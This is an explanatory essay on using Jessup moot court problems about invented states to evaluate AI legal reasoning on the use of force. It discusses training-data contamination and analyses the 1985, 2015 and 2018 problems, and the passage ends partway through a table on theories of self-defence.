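# Moot court problems about invented states as tests of AI legal reasoning on the use of force

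## What moot court problems are, and what it means for a test to be contaminated

A moot court is a simulated hearing in which law students argue an invented case before a panel of judges. The largest in the world is the Philip C. Jessup International Law Moot Court Competition. Its organisers invent states and the history of a dispute between them, and student teams argue the case as if before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations, which decides cases between states. In some years, one of the invented states has used armed force against another, and the students must argue whether it had the right to.

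Moot court problems about invented states look like good test material for large language models, the AI systems that learn from huge collections of text and can write legal argument. A model asked whether a real war was lawful may simply repeat what a government or a professor has written about that war. If the war is invented, there are no government statements about it to repeat. Whether this is enough to show that a model reasons about the law depends on how the problems are created, what law they raise, and what text the model was trained on.

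### How the Jessup works

The International Law Students Association (ILSA) runs the Jessup competition, which dates from 1960 and draws more than 800 teams from over 100 countries, according to ILSA's *Jessup 2027*. Each season is based on one document, called the Problem or compromis. In diplomacy, a compromis is a special agreement by which states submit a dispute to a court, and the Problem takes that form. ILSA's *About the Jessup* describes the Problem as a compilation of agreed facts about a dispute that the two states have brought to the International Court of Justice (ICJ).

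One of the two states, the applicant, brings the claim, and the other, the respondent, answers it. Every team has to argue for both sides, so it writes a memorial (written pleading) for each and prepares two 45-minute oral arguments. A team that submits only one memorial faces disqualification under ILSA's *The Official Rules of the 2026 Philip C. Jessup International Law Moot*. In the preliminary rounds, each team pleads twice as applicant and twice as respondent. From 2027, the top third of teams at the international stage will plead once more on each side, according to ILSA's *Jessup 2027 Rules Released*.

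Under the rules, a memorial's statement of facts should keep to what the Problem stipulates and what necessarily follows from it, so a team cannot add, for example, that its state gave a warning before it fired. But teams research the law themselves, searching treaties, judgments and scholarly writing with some help from a set of basic materials that ILSA posts. They have up to 9,500 words for the legal argument proper. At the hearing, two speakers per side share the 45 minutes, normally before three judges, who question them during their arguments.

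ILSA releases the Problem in September. Memorials are due in January, national rounds take place between January and March, and the international rounds are in March or April. For the current season, ILSA scheduled the release for 15 September 2026 and the international rounds for 27 March to 4 April 2027 in Toronto, the first time they will be held outside the United States.

Work on a Problem starts long before its release. ILSA's *Call for Jessup 2027 Problem Proposals* (2025) asked for outlines by November 2025, each with four timely issues of international law framed so that both sides could present strong arguments. The selection criteria included the balance of the questions and a fact pattern that was both realistic and provocative. A well-balanced Problem gives neither side an easy win. Because the facts should be realistic, writers tend to draw on real events, so an invented dispute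 may well have a source conflict, a real event on which they modelled it.

The authors also write a bench memorandum, a guide to the law and the authorities that only the judges may see. ILSA disqualifies any team that uses it, and nobody who has had access to it may judge a practice round.

Judges reward good argument, regardless of which state ought to win. In ILSA's *Guide for Judging Memorials*, the score is the sum of five equally weighted sub-scores of 10 to 20 points each, and a perfectly average memorial gets 75 in total. The accompanying checklist has judges look at whether a memorial states the rule it relies on, applies the facts to that rule rather than merely making assertions, and addresses the weak points of its own case. For a different contest, the World Human Rights Moot, the Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria's *Appendix C Instructions to judges* states the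 principle more explicitly: scoring must not reflect the merits of the case, because teams do not choose their side, and a team may lose the argument and still win the session.

That is fair to students, but it limits what a moot court score can establish about a human or a machine. A high score is evidence that the competitor can build a case for an assigned side, but much weaker evidence that the competitor could tell which of the two cases is better.

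### The law on force

The jus ad bellum is the law on when a state may use force. A separate body of law, the jus in bello, governs how a state must fight once it has started. Whether an air strike was lawful self-defence is a jus ad bellum question.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the United Nations, forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. Nolte and Randelzhofer (2012), in *Article 51*, a chapter of a commentary on the Charter, identify two exceptions that still apply. The first is enforcement action under Chapter VII, which allows the Security Council to authorise states to use force in response to threats to the peace. The second is self-defence under Article 51. Most disputes concern self-defence, because states invoke it for almost every use of force they undertake on their own initiative.

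Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs against a Member of the United Nations". A state may defend itself or another state that is under attack (collective self-defence). It must report its measures to the Security Council immediately and stop once the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Customary law adds two limits that are not in the article's wording. Necessity means, roughly, that peaceful means would not have been enough. Proportionality means that the response may not go beyond what is needed to stop the attack.

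A lawyer assessing an invented air strike works through a sequence of questions. Did one state use force against another? Did the Security Council authorise it? If not, had an armed attack occurred, and who was responsible for it? Was force necessary, and was the amount proportionate? If there was no armed attack, the inquiry ends, at least on the majority view of the law, which is why so much of the argument is about what counts as an "armed attack".

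"Armed attack" is narrower than "use of force". Nolte and Randelzhofer conclude that a state can suffer unlawful force and still have no right to strike back across the border, which they admit seems counter-intuitive at first. If a neighbour's patrol fires a few shots over the frontier, the victim may use force on its own territory, take non-violent measures, or go to the Security Council. The gap between the two is meant to stop small incidents from growing into wars.

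Three judgments of the ICJ carry most of this:

- In the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), a case about American support for rebels and other operations against Nicaragua, the Court treated an armed attack as a precondition of self-defence. The International Court of Justice rejected the American plea of collective self-defence by twelve votes to three.
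- In *Oil Platforms* (2003), on American attacks on Iranian oil installations in the Gulf, the Court reaffirmed the requirement and found that the United States had not shown that Iran had carried out an armed attack on it.
- In *Armed Activities* (2005), the Court rejected Uganda's claim that it had acted in self-defence in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, since the rebel attacks of which Uganda complained were not attributable to the Congolese state.

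### Why there is often no agreed answer

A test normally has an answer key, but one is hard to find in this field, partly because courts seldom supply it. The ICJ can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and a state that has just bombed its neighbour has little reason to do so. Nolte and Randelzhofer write that states have gone on using force unilaterally to a significant extent since 1945, and that today they plead self-defence for almost every such use. Yet they cite only the three judgments just listed in support of the gap between "use of force" and "armed attack", and they consider that one of those confirms it only indirectly.

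The other reason is that states and scholars disagree about the rules themselves, including whether there is a gap between an unlawful use of force and an armed attack. Some writers deny that the gap exists and treat any unlawful use of force as enough to trigger self-defence. Others accept that a small attack falls below Article 51 but would still permit proportionate defensive force against it. Judge Bruno Simma took a position of this kind in his separate opinion in *Oil Platforms*. He argued that a state may defend itself against hostile military action below the threshold, but with a more limited range of responses and without help from allies. The Court in *Nicaragua* had left open whether countermeasures against such lesser acts may include force. Nolte and Randelzhofer reply that proportionality is too indeterminate a standard to keep small exchanges from escalating, so the threshold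 is needed to prevent escalation. Their view is the prevailing one, but a competent advocate can plead against it.

A second dispute concerns the word "inherent", which Article 51 attaches to the right of self-defence. The prevailing reading is that the Charter leaves no right of self-defence except against an armed attack. The rival reading is that an older and wider customary right survives alongside the Charter, and writers have used it to defend actions such as rescuing a state's own nationals abroad. Anticipatory self-defence, meaning force that a state uses before an armed attack has occurred, is controversial partly because of this dispute. It is harder to justify if the Charter's words are exhaustive than if the older right survives.

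Closer reading does not settle these disagreements. Nolte and Randelzhofer trace many of them to deeper differences over how international law changes, such as how much state practice it takes to reinterpret a treaty, and over what the threats of a given period require. Anyone who writes an answer key for a question on the use of force therefore has to choose between readings of the law or say which conclusion follows under each.

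Moot court problems do remove one large source of disagreement. In real disputes about self-defence, according to the same commentary, questions of fact (who fired, on whose orders, with what damage) arise even more often than questions of legal interpretation. The Problem stipulates these facts, except where it is deliberately vague. That leaves mostly the law and its application, which suits a test of legal reasoning. But a good result gives little indication of how a model would handle contested evidence.

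### Three levels of contamination

A language model learns from text that its developers collected up to a certain date, called its training cut-off. A test is contaminated when that text includes a test item, its answer, or commentary that gives the answer away. Moot court problems can be contaminated at three levels, and different safeguards protect against each.

1. *The item itself.* The training data contain the Problem. Example: a Problem from several years ago is on a public website, and the model has seen the names of the states, the numbered paragraphs and the questions before anyone puts them in front of it.
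2. *The answer.* The training data contain a document that works the Problem out. Example: a bench memorandum has found its way online after the season, and the model has read which arguments the organisers expected from the applicant and which from the respondent.
3. *Commentary on the source conflict.* The training data contain neither the Problem nor any solution to it, but plenty about the real event behind it. Example: an invented state bombs an invented neighbour's nuclear reactor. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and lawyers have been writing about the raid ever since; the bibliography to Nolte and Randelzhofer's chapter includes a whole book on it.

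The first level does little harm by itself, because whoever takes the test receives the Problem anyway, and the Problem does not reveal who wins. It matters mostly as a warning, because when a Problem has been public for years, people have had time to publish solutions to it.

The second level is the familiar kind of cheating, which the Jessup's own rules guard against. Judges must keep the memorandum strictly confidential, and teams may not post their memorials where outsiders can read them while the competition is running. But these rules exist to keep one season's contest fair, and were never meant to keep a text out of a training set for a decade. The same organisation makes Problems from recent years available for reference and has an annual Jessup Compendium in print.

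Neither secrecy nor novelty removes the third level of contamination. Suppose ILSA released a Problem this morning. No existing model could have trained on it, and no solution would exist. But if its writers had based it on a famous war, every current model would still have trained on thousands of pages about whether that war was legal. Changing the names of the countries may hide the resemblance from a search engine, but there is no reason to assume that new names conceal it from a system that has learned to match patterns across all its training data. A Problem avoids this kind of contamination only if the conflict it is based on took place after the training cut-off, or if its facts have no close real counterpart.

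The Jessup Problems for 2026 and 2027 also don't focus on the use of force. The University of Mainz (2025) listed the four issues for 2026 as intervention in ICJ proceedings, indigenous peoples' rights over rare earth minerals, general principles of law, and state immunity. For 2027, ILSA announced gender apartheid, a mass influx of asylum seekers, AI-generated sanctions lists, and a government that came to power in a coup. The 2026 rules also barred participating institutions and individuals from using that year's Problem for anything but the competition. A researcher who wants a Problem on force has to use an older one, which has had more time to leak at the first two levels, or write a new one.

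### Knowing the law and repeating a verdict

Recalling treaties, judgments and doctrine is part of the skill being tested. Nobody can assess a claim of self-defence without knowing Article 51, and an advocate doesn't reason better for never having heard of *Nicaragua*. The Jessup rewards this kind of knowledge, since ILSA has judges mark the extent and use of research, among other things. Recall contaminates the test when the model remembers a published verdict on the same facts.

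Suppose, for example, that Avaria sends weapons to rebels in Belmora. Belmora declares itself under attack and asks Costrel for help, and Costrel bombs the Avarian arms depots and pleads collective self-defence. A lawyer will remember from *Nicaragua* that supplying rebels with weapons is not in itself an armed attack, while sending armed bands over a border to fight on a serious scale can be one. Because Avaria only sent weapons, there was no armed attack under the Court's rule, and the plea fails.

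A second version of the problem changes one paragraph. Avaria's government has itself sent the fighters, several hundred of them, and they have overrun two Belmoran towns. Under the same rule, there probably was an armed attack, and the argument moves on to whether Costrel's bombing was necessary and proportionate. Someone who had only noticed that the story resembles Nicaragua's, and remembered that the intervening power lost, would give the same answer to both versions and be right about the first only by luck.

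Both of these people drew on the same judgment, but they used different parts of it. A judgment contains a rule, which a lawyer can apply to new facts, and a result, which holds only for the old facts. So contamination at the third level can't be defined by a list of forbidden documents, and a mention of the source conflict in a model's answer doesn't prove contamination by itself. International lawyers cite past incidents as evidence of state practice, and the Jessup checklist includes examples of it among the things judges should look for. A memorial on a bombed reactor may therefore be right to discuss the raid of 1981. The memorial is flawed if it uses the conclusion about 1981 in place of an argument about the reactor in the Problem. The flaw is easiest to see when the Problem differs from 1981 on a point that matters.

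The duty to plead both sides gives some protection against contamination. A model that has absorbed a widely shared verdict ("the raid was illegal") still has to write the best case for the state that carried out the raid, and knowing the verdict doesn't supply that case. The protection is only partial, because the losing side's arguments about a well-known conflict also survive in official letters and the work of dissenting scholars, and a model can recall them.

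A model may reach a conclusion about an invented use of force, or plead a case on it, by applying the rules to the stipulated facts or by drawing on what others have already concluded about the real war on which the Problem is based. A single good answer cannot show which method the model used. When the Problem stays close to its source, both methods produce much the same paragraph. An evaluator can tell them apart only when the facts depart from the source or when discussion of the source cannot have been in the model's training data.

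## The 1985 problem: a strike on a nuclear plant that resembles a real one

In the 1985 Jessup Problem, one state bombs another's nuclear weapons plant just before the plant starts operating. The Problem closely resembles Israel's bombing of a nuclear reactor near Baghdad in June 1981, so its invented names give little protection.

### The facts of Icbam v. Mirva

*The Nuclear Free Zone Case* (D'Amato, Feinrider and Rodger, 1985) sets the dispute in an invented region called Eurasia. Its fifteen states all belong to the United Nations and to a regional organisation, the Conclave of Eurasian Unity. One of them, Icbam, claims land that its neighbours hold and fought a series of border conflicts over these claims in the late 1970s. There has been no serious fighting since March 1980.

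The other fourteen states have ratified the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Icbam signed the NPT but never ratified it, and a new government withdrew the signature. By the end of February 1983, the fourteen had also concluded the Treaty of Telleraviv, which declares the region a nuclear-free zone. Icbam took no part in it. Events then moved quickly:

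- Over the next three months, reliable reports reached the other members that Icbam was building a nuclear weapons plant in its Sorgred Desert.
- On 22 September, the Conclave called on Icbam to dismantle the plant and join both treaties. It also notified the UN Security Council of the dispute.
- On 29 September, the Security Council shelved the matter indefinitely, because it had become clear that a veto would block any action.
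- On 14 December, Icbam replied that it expected to have a nuclear weapons capability by the end of the year. The weapons would be only for defence against states outside the Conclave. But Icbam also said that it would do whatever was necessary to protect its "historic patrimony".
- On 21 December, the Conclave urged Icbam to reconsider, and Icbam's delegate announced a boycott of further meetings on the subject.

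On 1 January 1984, the Conclave met from 8 a.m. to noon without Icbam and took all its decisions by 14 votes to 0. It authorised one member, Mirva, to destroy the plant with conventional weapons. Mirvan jets destroyed it at 10 a.m., killing three technicians. Icbam asks the ICJ to declare the attack illegal and to award it just under $235 million. Mirva asks the Court to find that the strike was lawful and that it owes nothing.

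The Association of Student International Law Societies, which then ran the competition, answered some of the teams' questions about these facts in its *Clarifications* (1985). It said that the raid released no significant radioactivity and that the Conclave's meetings complied with its own rules on notice and quorum. It was still unclear whether the Conclave voted to authorise the strike before it happened, because the strike took place halfway through the meeting and the facts give no time for the vote. The Conclave's telegram to the UN implies that the vote came first, but a careful advocate for Icbam could ask for proof.

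### Did Mirva have a right to strike?

In the bench memorandum, *Memorandum for Judges*, Feinrider and Jimenez (1985) set out the arguments they expected from each side. They begin with Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". Mirva first argues that its strike harmed neither, since it seized no land and left Icbam's government as independent as before. Icbam replies that the Court should not let states make exceptions to Article 2(4), because it is weak states' only protection from strong ones.

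The students Beers and Motherway (1985), arguing for Mirva in *Memorial for the Respondent*, added that the strike served the Charter's purposes, which include regulating armaments. Another student team, Blackstone, Cooley and Stolzman (1985), arguing for Icbam in *Memorial for the Applicant*, answered that a state has sovereignty over its airspace, so a bombing raid violates its territorial integrity even if the bombers go home afterwards.

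If the strike did breach Article 2(4), Mirva needs an exception, and Icbam had attacked nobody since 1980. Mirva therefore relies on the wider reading of "inherent" in Article 51, under which the older customary right survives, and adds that the drafters wrote "if an armed attack occurs", not "only if". Blackstone and colleagues reply that an exception to a general prohibition has to be read narrowly, or it destroys the prohibition. (Beers and Motherway misquote the article here. They print "customary right" where the Charter has "inherent right", which assumes the very point that the two sides dispute.)

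Even lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defence impose conditions on it. The usual starting point is the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence so immediate and overwhelming that it left no choice of means and no time to deliberate.

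Imminence is the hardest condition for Mirva, because Icbam did not yet have a bomb. Feinrider and Jimenez expected Mirva to argue that the scale of the possible harm makes up for its low imminence. Mirva could add that Icbam itself had announced a date. Beers and Motherway argue that the threat became imminent even earlier, when the Conclave verified that the plant was for weapons. They say Icbam was so close that it could deliver a warhead almost instantly once the plant was operating, and that the Conclave did not have to let its own forces be destroyed before it could lawfully act. Icbam answers that owning a weapon is not the same as threatening to use it, and that at least half a dozen other states already owned nuclear weapons.

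Icbam had also promised that the weapons were not for use against the Conclave. Blackstone and colleagues treat this promise as legally binding, relying on the ICJ's *Nuclear Tests* case of 1974. Beers and Motherway call it illusory because fallout would spread beyond the borders of Icbam's enemies, and because Icbam still claims its neighbours' land, which gives them reason to doubt its word.

The sides also disagree about whether Mirva had tried every alternative to force. The Conclave had passed two resolutions and gone to the Security Council. Blackstone and colleagues list untried options, including economic sanctions, further negotiation and an appeal to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. This is a strong point for Icbam, although the plant was apparently days from operating and sanctions take time.

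### Could the Conclave authorise the strike?

Mirva's second defence is that it acted for a regional organisation, the Conclave. Article 52 of the Charter allows regional organisations to deal with matters of peace and security that are suitable for regional action. The Conclave's constitution, which Icbam had accepted, lets members decide on measures when anything endangers the peace of the region. A decision to use armed force needs 80 percent of the votes, and Mirva had 14 out of 15.

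The obstacle is Article 53, which forbids regional organisations from taking enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation, and the Council had not authorised the strike. Beers and Motherway argue that the strike was peacekeeping, not enforcement. They say that an operation is peacekeeping if the state where the force operates has consented, and that Icbam consented in advance by joining the Conclave and staying in it. They also argue that the Council's paralysis since the early Cold War was a fundamental change of circumstances, which released states from having to seek its authorisation.

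Blackstone and colleagues reply that bombing a state against its will is enforcement by any definition. They deny that the Council was paralysed, citing the peacekeeping forces it authorised in the Congo, Cyprus, the Middle East and Lebanon. They also argue that the UN's founders foresaw that states might misuse the veto, so its misuse is not a change of circumstances. Their memorial is weak on Icbam's consent, however, because it discusses an article about the Conclave's legal personality but not the provision most damaging to Icbam, which lets the members vote for armed force.

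A better answer for Icbam, from the bench memorandum, is that a regional organisation can't authorise what the Charter forbids its members to do individually. On that view, the 14-0 vote doesn't affect whether the strike was lawful.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 comes up under both defences. The United States blockaded Cuba to keep out Soviet nuclear missiles, and Mirva cites this as a precedent for anticipatory self-defence. But Blackstone and colleagues point out that the United States had justified the blockade as regional action under Article 52 and avoided Article 51. So the precedent supports Mirva's second defence more than its first.

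Mirva also argues that nuclear weapons are illegal in themselves, which would make the plant an earlier wrong by Icbam. A second team's pleading, the Jessup Competition's *Memorial for the Respondent* (1985), goes further and calls Icbam's conduct a crime against humanity. Icbam claims compensation even if the strike was lawful, by analogy with a government that must pay for private property it takes for a public purpose.

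### The memorandum names the source conflict

Feinrider and Jimenez told judges that Israel's attack on the Iraqi reactor "raised many of the same issues contained in this ...". No court had judged Israel's conduct, but they recommended the articles and arguments about it as "a fruitful source of authority and state practice". They expected Mirva to borrow its narrow reading of Article 2(4) from Israel's defenders and to cite the raid as a precedent.

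Anthony D'Amato, one of the Problem's three authors, had contributed to that literature. Beers and Motherway cite his 1983 article on the raid in the *American Journal of International Law*, and the memorandum mentions his testimony about it to a US Senate committee. The students easily found the rest of the literature. Another pleading for Icbam, the Jessup Competition's *Memorial for the Applicant* (1985), lists five articles whose titles refer to the raid.

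All of this was in print before the first team pleaded, and lawyers have kept writing about attacks on nuclear sites, most recently about the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026. A language model therefore doesn't need to have seen the names Icbam and Mirva to recall the commentary on the 1981 strike and its conclusions. A nuclear plant, a surprise air strike and a plea of anticipatory self-defence are enough to prompt that recall.

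### Does the condemnation of 1981 carry over?

The Security Council's conclusion is the most tempting one to borrow. Feinrider and Jimenez report that in Resolution 487 (1981) the Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack as a "clear violation of the Charter". They thought that Icbam ought to cite the resolution. A model that pleads for Icbam should cite it too, but the test is what the model does after citing it.

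A model that only recalls the Council's condemnation of the strike on Iraq's nuclear reactor will conclude that Mirva broke the law by striking a nuclear plant. Reasoning about the problem requires checking whether the two cases are alike in the respects that mattered to the Council. Feinrider and Jimenez give Mirva's reply, which is that Iraq was a party to the NPT and never claimed to be developing nuclear weapons, whereas Icbam was not a party and had announced that it was building them. The memorials add further differences, some of which favour Icbam.

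| | Israel's strike, 1981 | Mirva's strike | Whom the difference helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Iraq was a party | Icbam never ratified and withdrew its signature | Disputed |
| Purpose of the plant | Iraq claimed no weapons programme | Icbam admitted one | Mirva |
| Threats | Iraq had repeatedly threatened Israel, according to Blackstone and colleagues | Icbam promised not to use the weapons against the Conclave | Icbam |
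| Diplomacy | The United States said that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means | Two resolutions and a referral to the Security Council | Mirva |
| Authorisation | Israel acted alone | A regional vote of 14-0 | Mirva, if a regional body can authorise force |

The fact in the first row, Icbam's absence from the NPT, helps both states. It supports Mirva because the danger is greater when Icbam has not promised to stay without nuclear weapons. But it also means that Icbam broke no promise by building the plant. Blackstone and colleagues argue that self-defence must respond to a breach of a legal duty owed to the defending state, and that Icbam, bound by neither treaty, owed Mirva no such duty.

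How much these differences matter depends on why the 1981 strike was unlawful. Under the majority reading of Article 51, it was unlawful because Iraq had not carried out an armed attack. Icbam had not carried out one either, so on that reading the condemnation applies fully to the strike on Icbam, regardless of its weapons programme. If the reason was narrower, for instance that the threat from Iraq was not imminent or that Israel had not exhausted diplomacy, Mirva has a real argument, because Icbam had announced a date and the Conclave had at least tried the Security Council. Blackstone and colleagues report that the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, explained her country's vote by Israel's failure to exhaust diplomacy.

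A grader should check whether the model notices the differences between the invented strike and the real one, and whether it says which of them matter under which reading of the law. The conclusion alone doesn't show this, because a model can answer that the strike was unlawful just by recalling the real case. That answer may well be right, so the grader should not require the model to reject the analogy.

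### The answers are online

A good answer is weaker evidence of legal reasoning than it seems, because a model may have learned it from published material. The 1985 Problem, the clarifications, the bench memorandum and two memorials for each side are openly available on ILSA's website. The memorandum contains Mirva's reply to Resolution 487 in a single sentence, and Beers and Motherway develop the reply in their memorial. To distinguish the two cases, they argue that Iraq had only a research facility, that Israel had itself refused to sign the NPT, and that Israel acted on an unverified suspicion while the Conclave had verified the facts.

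ILSA's history page lists every Problem from 1960 to 2026. Some of the early ones used real disputes, such as the Cuban agrarian reform in 1960 and passage through the Gulf of Aqaba in 1968. ILSA's *Jessup Compendium* collects each year's Problem, bench memorandum, award-winning memorials and results. HeinOnline's *Philip C. Jessup Library*, part of a legal research database, contains the problems, judges' briefs and leading memorials. The Jessup Competition's *Case Concerning the Helian Hyacinth* (2019), the Problem for the 2020 season, is also on the website of White & Case, the law firm that sponsors the international rounds.

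Evaluators who use an old Problem unchanged should therefore assume that the model may have seen both the question and the answer. This makes failure more informative than success. A model that cites Resolution 487 and stops has failed even though the better answer was available to learn. If a model does make the distinction, the evaluator learns little about how it did so, because it may have remembered the answer.

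Mistakes in the old documents can help show whether a model has absorbed those documents. In one passage, Feinrider and Jimenez list the NPT as a treaty to which both Icbam and Mirva are parties, which contradicts the Problem and their own summary of the facts. Beers and Motherway date Icbam's announcement to December 1984, eleven months after the strike it supposedly provoked. A model that reads the Problem carefully has no reason to make either mistake. If it makes one anyway, it has probably absorbed the document containing it, although models also make mistakes of their own.

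The age of the documents also helps reveal copying. The memorials predate the ICJ's *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986 and its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons of 1996, both of which a competent memorial written today would use. A new memorial that rests only on authorities from before 1985 looks like a copy. The bench memorandum also predates both decisions, so it is no longer a sound answer key, and anyone who reuses the Problem has to update it.

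Searching a training set for the states' names is a less reliable check. The software that converted the scanned memorials into text misread Mirva as "Hirva" and Icbam as "lcbam" or "Iebam" in many places, so an exact search will miss some passages. It will also miss articles about the 1981 raid that don't mention Icbam.

Even without contamination, this Problem would test how a model handles an analogy more than how it handles a complicated set of facts. Feinrider and Jimenez warned that teams would find the facts less useful than in previous years, and that the arguments would depend on knowledge of the sources of law and on analogy. They added that on some issues one side might have far more law to support it.

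### A second example: East Agnostica

The 2015 Problem has far more facts and resembles a different event. ILSA's *Special Agreement* (2014) concerns two neighbouring states, Agnostica and Reverentia. Most of the ethnic Reverentians in Agnostica live in its eastern province, which has the world's only deposits of Marthite, a mineral used in traditional Reverentian medicine. After scientists discover that Marthite can treat serious childhood diseases, Agnostica ends a 1938 treaty that let Reverentia mine and sell it, and then makes it a crime to possess the mineral without a licence. A young miner dies in jail, and protests spread. Sixty demonstrators die in a clash on 26 December 2012.

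In January 2013, Reverentia's parliament passes a resolution authorising its president to recognise a referendum on secession and to take "all measures necessary" for the security of the new state. Agnostica's prime minister calls the resolution an act of aggression against her country's territorial integrity. East Agnostica then secedes, and Reverentia annexes it. Article 2(4) forbids threats of force as well as the use of force, so the wording of the resolution matters apart from the annexation.

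The Problem will remind most readers of Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea, which Rossi discusses in *Ex Injuria Jus Non Oritur, Ex Factis Jus Oritur*. The Problem is dated 2 September 2014, and teams argued it at the international rounds from 5 to 11 April 2015, according to ILSA's *Jessup 2015 International Rounds Program* (2015). The timing fits a Problem inspired by Crimea, but the invented crisis takes place a year earlier than the real one, and the dates alone don't prove that the writers had Crimea in mind. This hardly matters for a test of recall, because a model can match the Problem to Crimea whether or not the writers intended the resemblance.

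This Problem is no better protected than the one from 1985. ILSA's site has one team's pleadings for both sides, the Jessup Competition's *Memorial for the Applicant* (2015) and *Memorial for the Respondent* (2015). A university repository holds another copy of the Problem under the title *The 2015 Philip C. Jessup International Law Moot Court Competition* (2015) and lists the two invented states as its authors.

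But its extra facts help an evaluator tell whether a model is reasoning from the file or from what it knows about Crimea. Agnostica's constitution lets the federal parliament dissolve the union by a three-quarters vote. When a member from the east proposed this, 29 of the 33 eastern delegates voted in favour and all 67 western delegates voted against, so the motion fell far short. A model that reasons from the file should see that the province had a lawful way out but failed to win the vote, and should then ask whether international law gave it another. A model that relies on Crimea may skip the vote or bring in facts that do not belong. It might discuss a naval base, for example, because Russia's Black Sea Fleet had its main base in Crimea, but Agnostica is landlocked.

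## The 2018 problem: an answer key for a question the law has not settled

The 2018 Problem has no obvious source conflict, unlike the 1985 Problem, which follows one real air strike so closely that a model can repeat what lawyers have written about it. In the 2018 Problem's part on force, one state sinks another's supply ship and then captures its nuclear-armed submarine, relying on an invented Security Council resolution. No state appears ever to have captured another's nuclear-armed submarine, so a model has no published verdict on a matching event to recall. The organisers' guide for judges is also unusually useful for grading answers, because it gives the result under each of three rival theories of self-defence without choosing between them.

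### The submarine and the supply ship

ILSA's *Case Concerning the Egart and the Ibra* (2017) sets out a dispute between Anduchenca, the applicant, and Rukaruku, the respondent. Rukaruku is a rich country of 100 million people with the strongest navy in its region. Anduchenca has 20 million people and has never joined the NPT. A general took power there in a coup in 1967. The Egart is a Rukarukan underwater drone that Anduchenca captured in 2015. The early part of the Problem concerns an arbitration over the drone, and the questions about the use of force arise from the Ibra, a submarine.

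In April 2017, Anduchenca's leader, General Tovarish, announced that his navy had a submarine with nuclear ballistic missiles. He called it a deterrent against anyone who kept infringing Anduchenca's sovereignty. The missiles could hit targets throughout the region from anywhere in its ocean. When other states expressed concern, the foreign minister replied that they were overreacting and that Anduchenca would never give up its right to such weapons.

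On 8 May, the Security Council adopted Resolution 3790 by nine votes to six, acting under Chapter VII of the Charter. Paragraph 4 authorises states to take "all measures commensurate with their specific circumstances" against the submarine to neutralise the threat from it. Rukaruku, then an elected member of the Council, spoke in favour. Anduchenca rejected the resolution as lawless and wrote that an attack on the submarine would be an attack on Anduchenca.

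At 4 a.m. on 6 June, two Rukarukan warships fired 12 cruise missiles at the Covfefe, an unarmed supply ship on the high seas, 250 nautical miles from Anduchenca's coast. The ship was taking food, water, bedding, medical supplies and communications equipment to the submarine Ibra. The warships had radioed it six times in the previous hour but received no reply. Four missiles hit, killing all 17 people on board: ten sailors and seven civilians who worked for a navy contractor. Rukaruku's prime minister explained that without the supplies the Ibra would have to surface, and the navy could then capture it.

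Eight days later, the navy found the Ibra about 20 nautical miles off Anduchenca's coast, outside its 12-mile territorial sea. Six warships surrounded the submarine and forced it to the surface with torpedoes. One ship swept the deck with machine-gun fire, and a boarding party took control. The crew surrendered, and Rukaruku later sent them home. The Problem mentions no deaths in this operation. On 19 June, the Council endorsed an agreement to dismantle the submarine.

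Anduchenca says that both operations breached a 1947 friendship treaty between the two states. Article 17 of that treaty repeats the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the Charter and adds "except as permitted under international law". In ILSA's *Bench Memorandum* (2018), the organisers tell judges to treat a breach of Article 17 as equivalent to a breach of Article 2(4), so the treaty gives the Court its jurisdiction without changing the law on force. (Since Anduchenca sued under the treaty, this Problem is not strictly a compromis. According to the organisers, it is the first in the competition's history that isn't.)

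### Does "all measures commensurate" include force?

ILSA treats both operations as uses of force and then looks for an exception. Rukaruku can plead that the Security Council authorised them, that they were self-defence, or both. Judges may not penalise a team for relying on only one of these defences.

The Security Council hardly ever writes "use of force" when it authorises force. It usually permits "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures", and lawyers now widely accept that these phrases include force. Resolution 3790 contains neither phrase, but the UN's Office of Legal Affairs wrote in 2003 that a resolution can authorise force without them. Whether it does depends on its ordinary meaning in context, its purpose, and the discussions that led to it.

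The organisers then compare paragraph 4 with five real resolutions that used nearly the same words. Resolutions 665 on Iraq (1990), 787 on Yugoslavia (1992) and 875 on Haiti (1993) let states stop ships and inspect their cargoes to enforce economic sanctions. Resolution 1973 on Libya (2011) let them carry out inspections under an arms embargo, and Resolution 2240 (2015), also on Libya, let them inspect and seize the vessels of migrant smugglers and human traffickers. One scholar calls these "Article 41½ resolutions" because they fall between Article 41 of the Charter, which covers measures without armed force, and Article 42, which covers military action.

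Each side can use the list to support its case. Anduchenca argues that the phrase permits states only to inspect and seize vessels. It adds that even if the phrase permits some force, sinking a supply ship with 17 people on board was not commensurate with the circumstances, and the torpedoes that brought the Ibra to the surface could have killed many more. Rukaruku replies that the earlier resolutions each named an activity, whereas paragraph 4 names only a goal. It argues that the Council left the means open and that the danger from a nuclear-armed submarine justified both operations.

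ILSA doesn't say who is right, and its summary of the arguments obscures a difference between the two incidents. If the phrase permits states to seize vessels, as Anduchenca says, then it may well permit what Rukaruku did to the Ibra, provided that the torpedoes were not excessive, but it doesn't permit the sinking of the Covfefe. A careful answer would therefore treat the incidents separately, because Anduchenca's narrow reading is a strong argument against the sinking but a weak one against the Ibra operation.

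This part of the Problem makes a good test because the crucial text, Resolution 3790, is invented. A model can and should recall the five real resolutions and what lawyers have said about them. But the answer depends on how Resolution 3790's wording differs from that of the real resolutions, and nobody had published an interpretation of the invented one when the Problem came out.

### Three theories of self-defence

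If the resolution did not authorise force, Rukaruku must rely on self-defence, but it acted before Anduchenca had attacked it. ILSA tells judges that there is no consensus on whether a state may use force in self-defence before it is attacked, and that the ICJ has expressly avoided the question. ILSA sets out three theories and gives a result for each.

| When a state may defend itself | Arguments for the theory | Could Rukaruku lawfully invoke self-defence? |
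|---|---|---|
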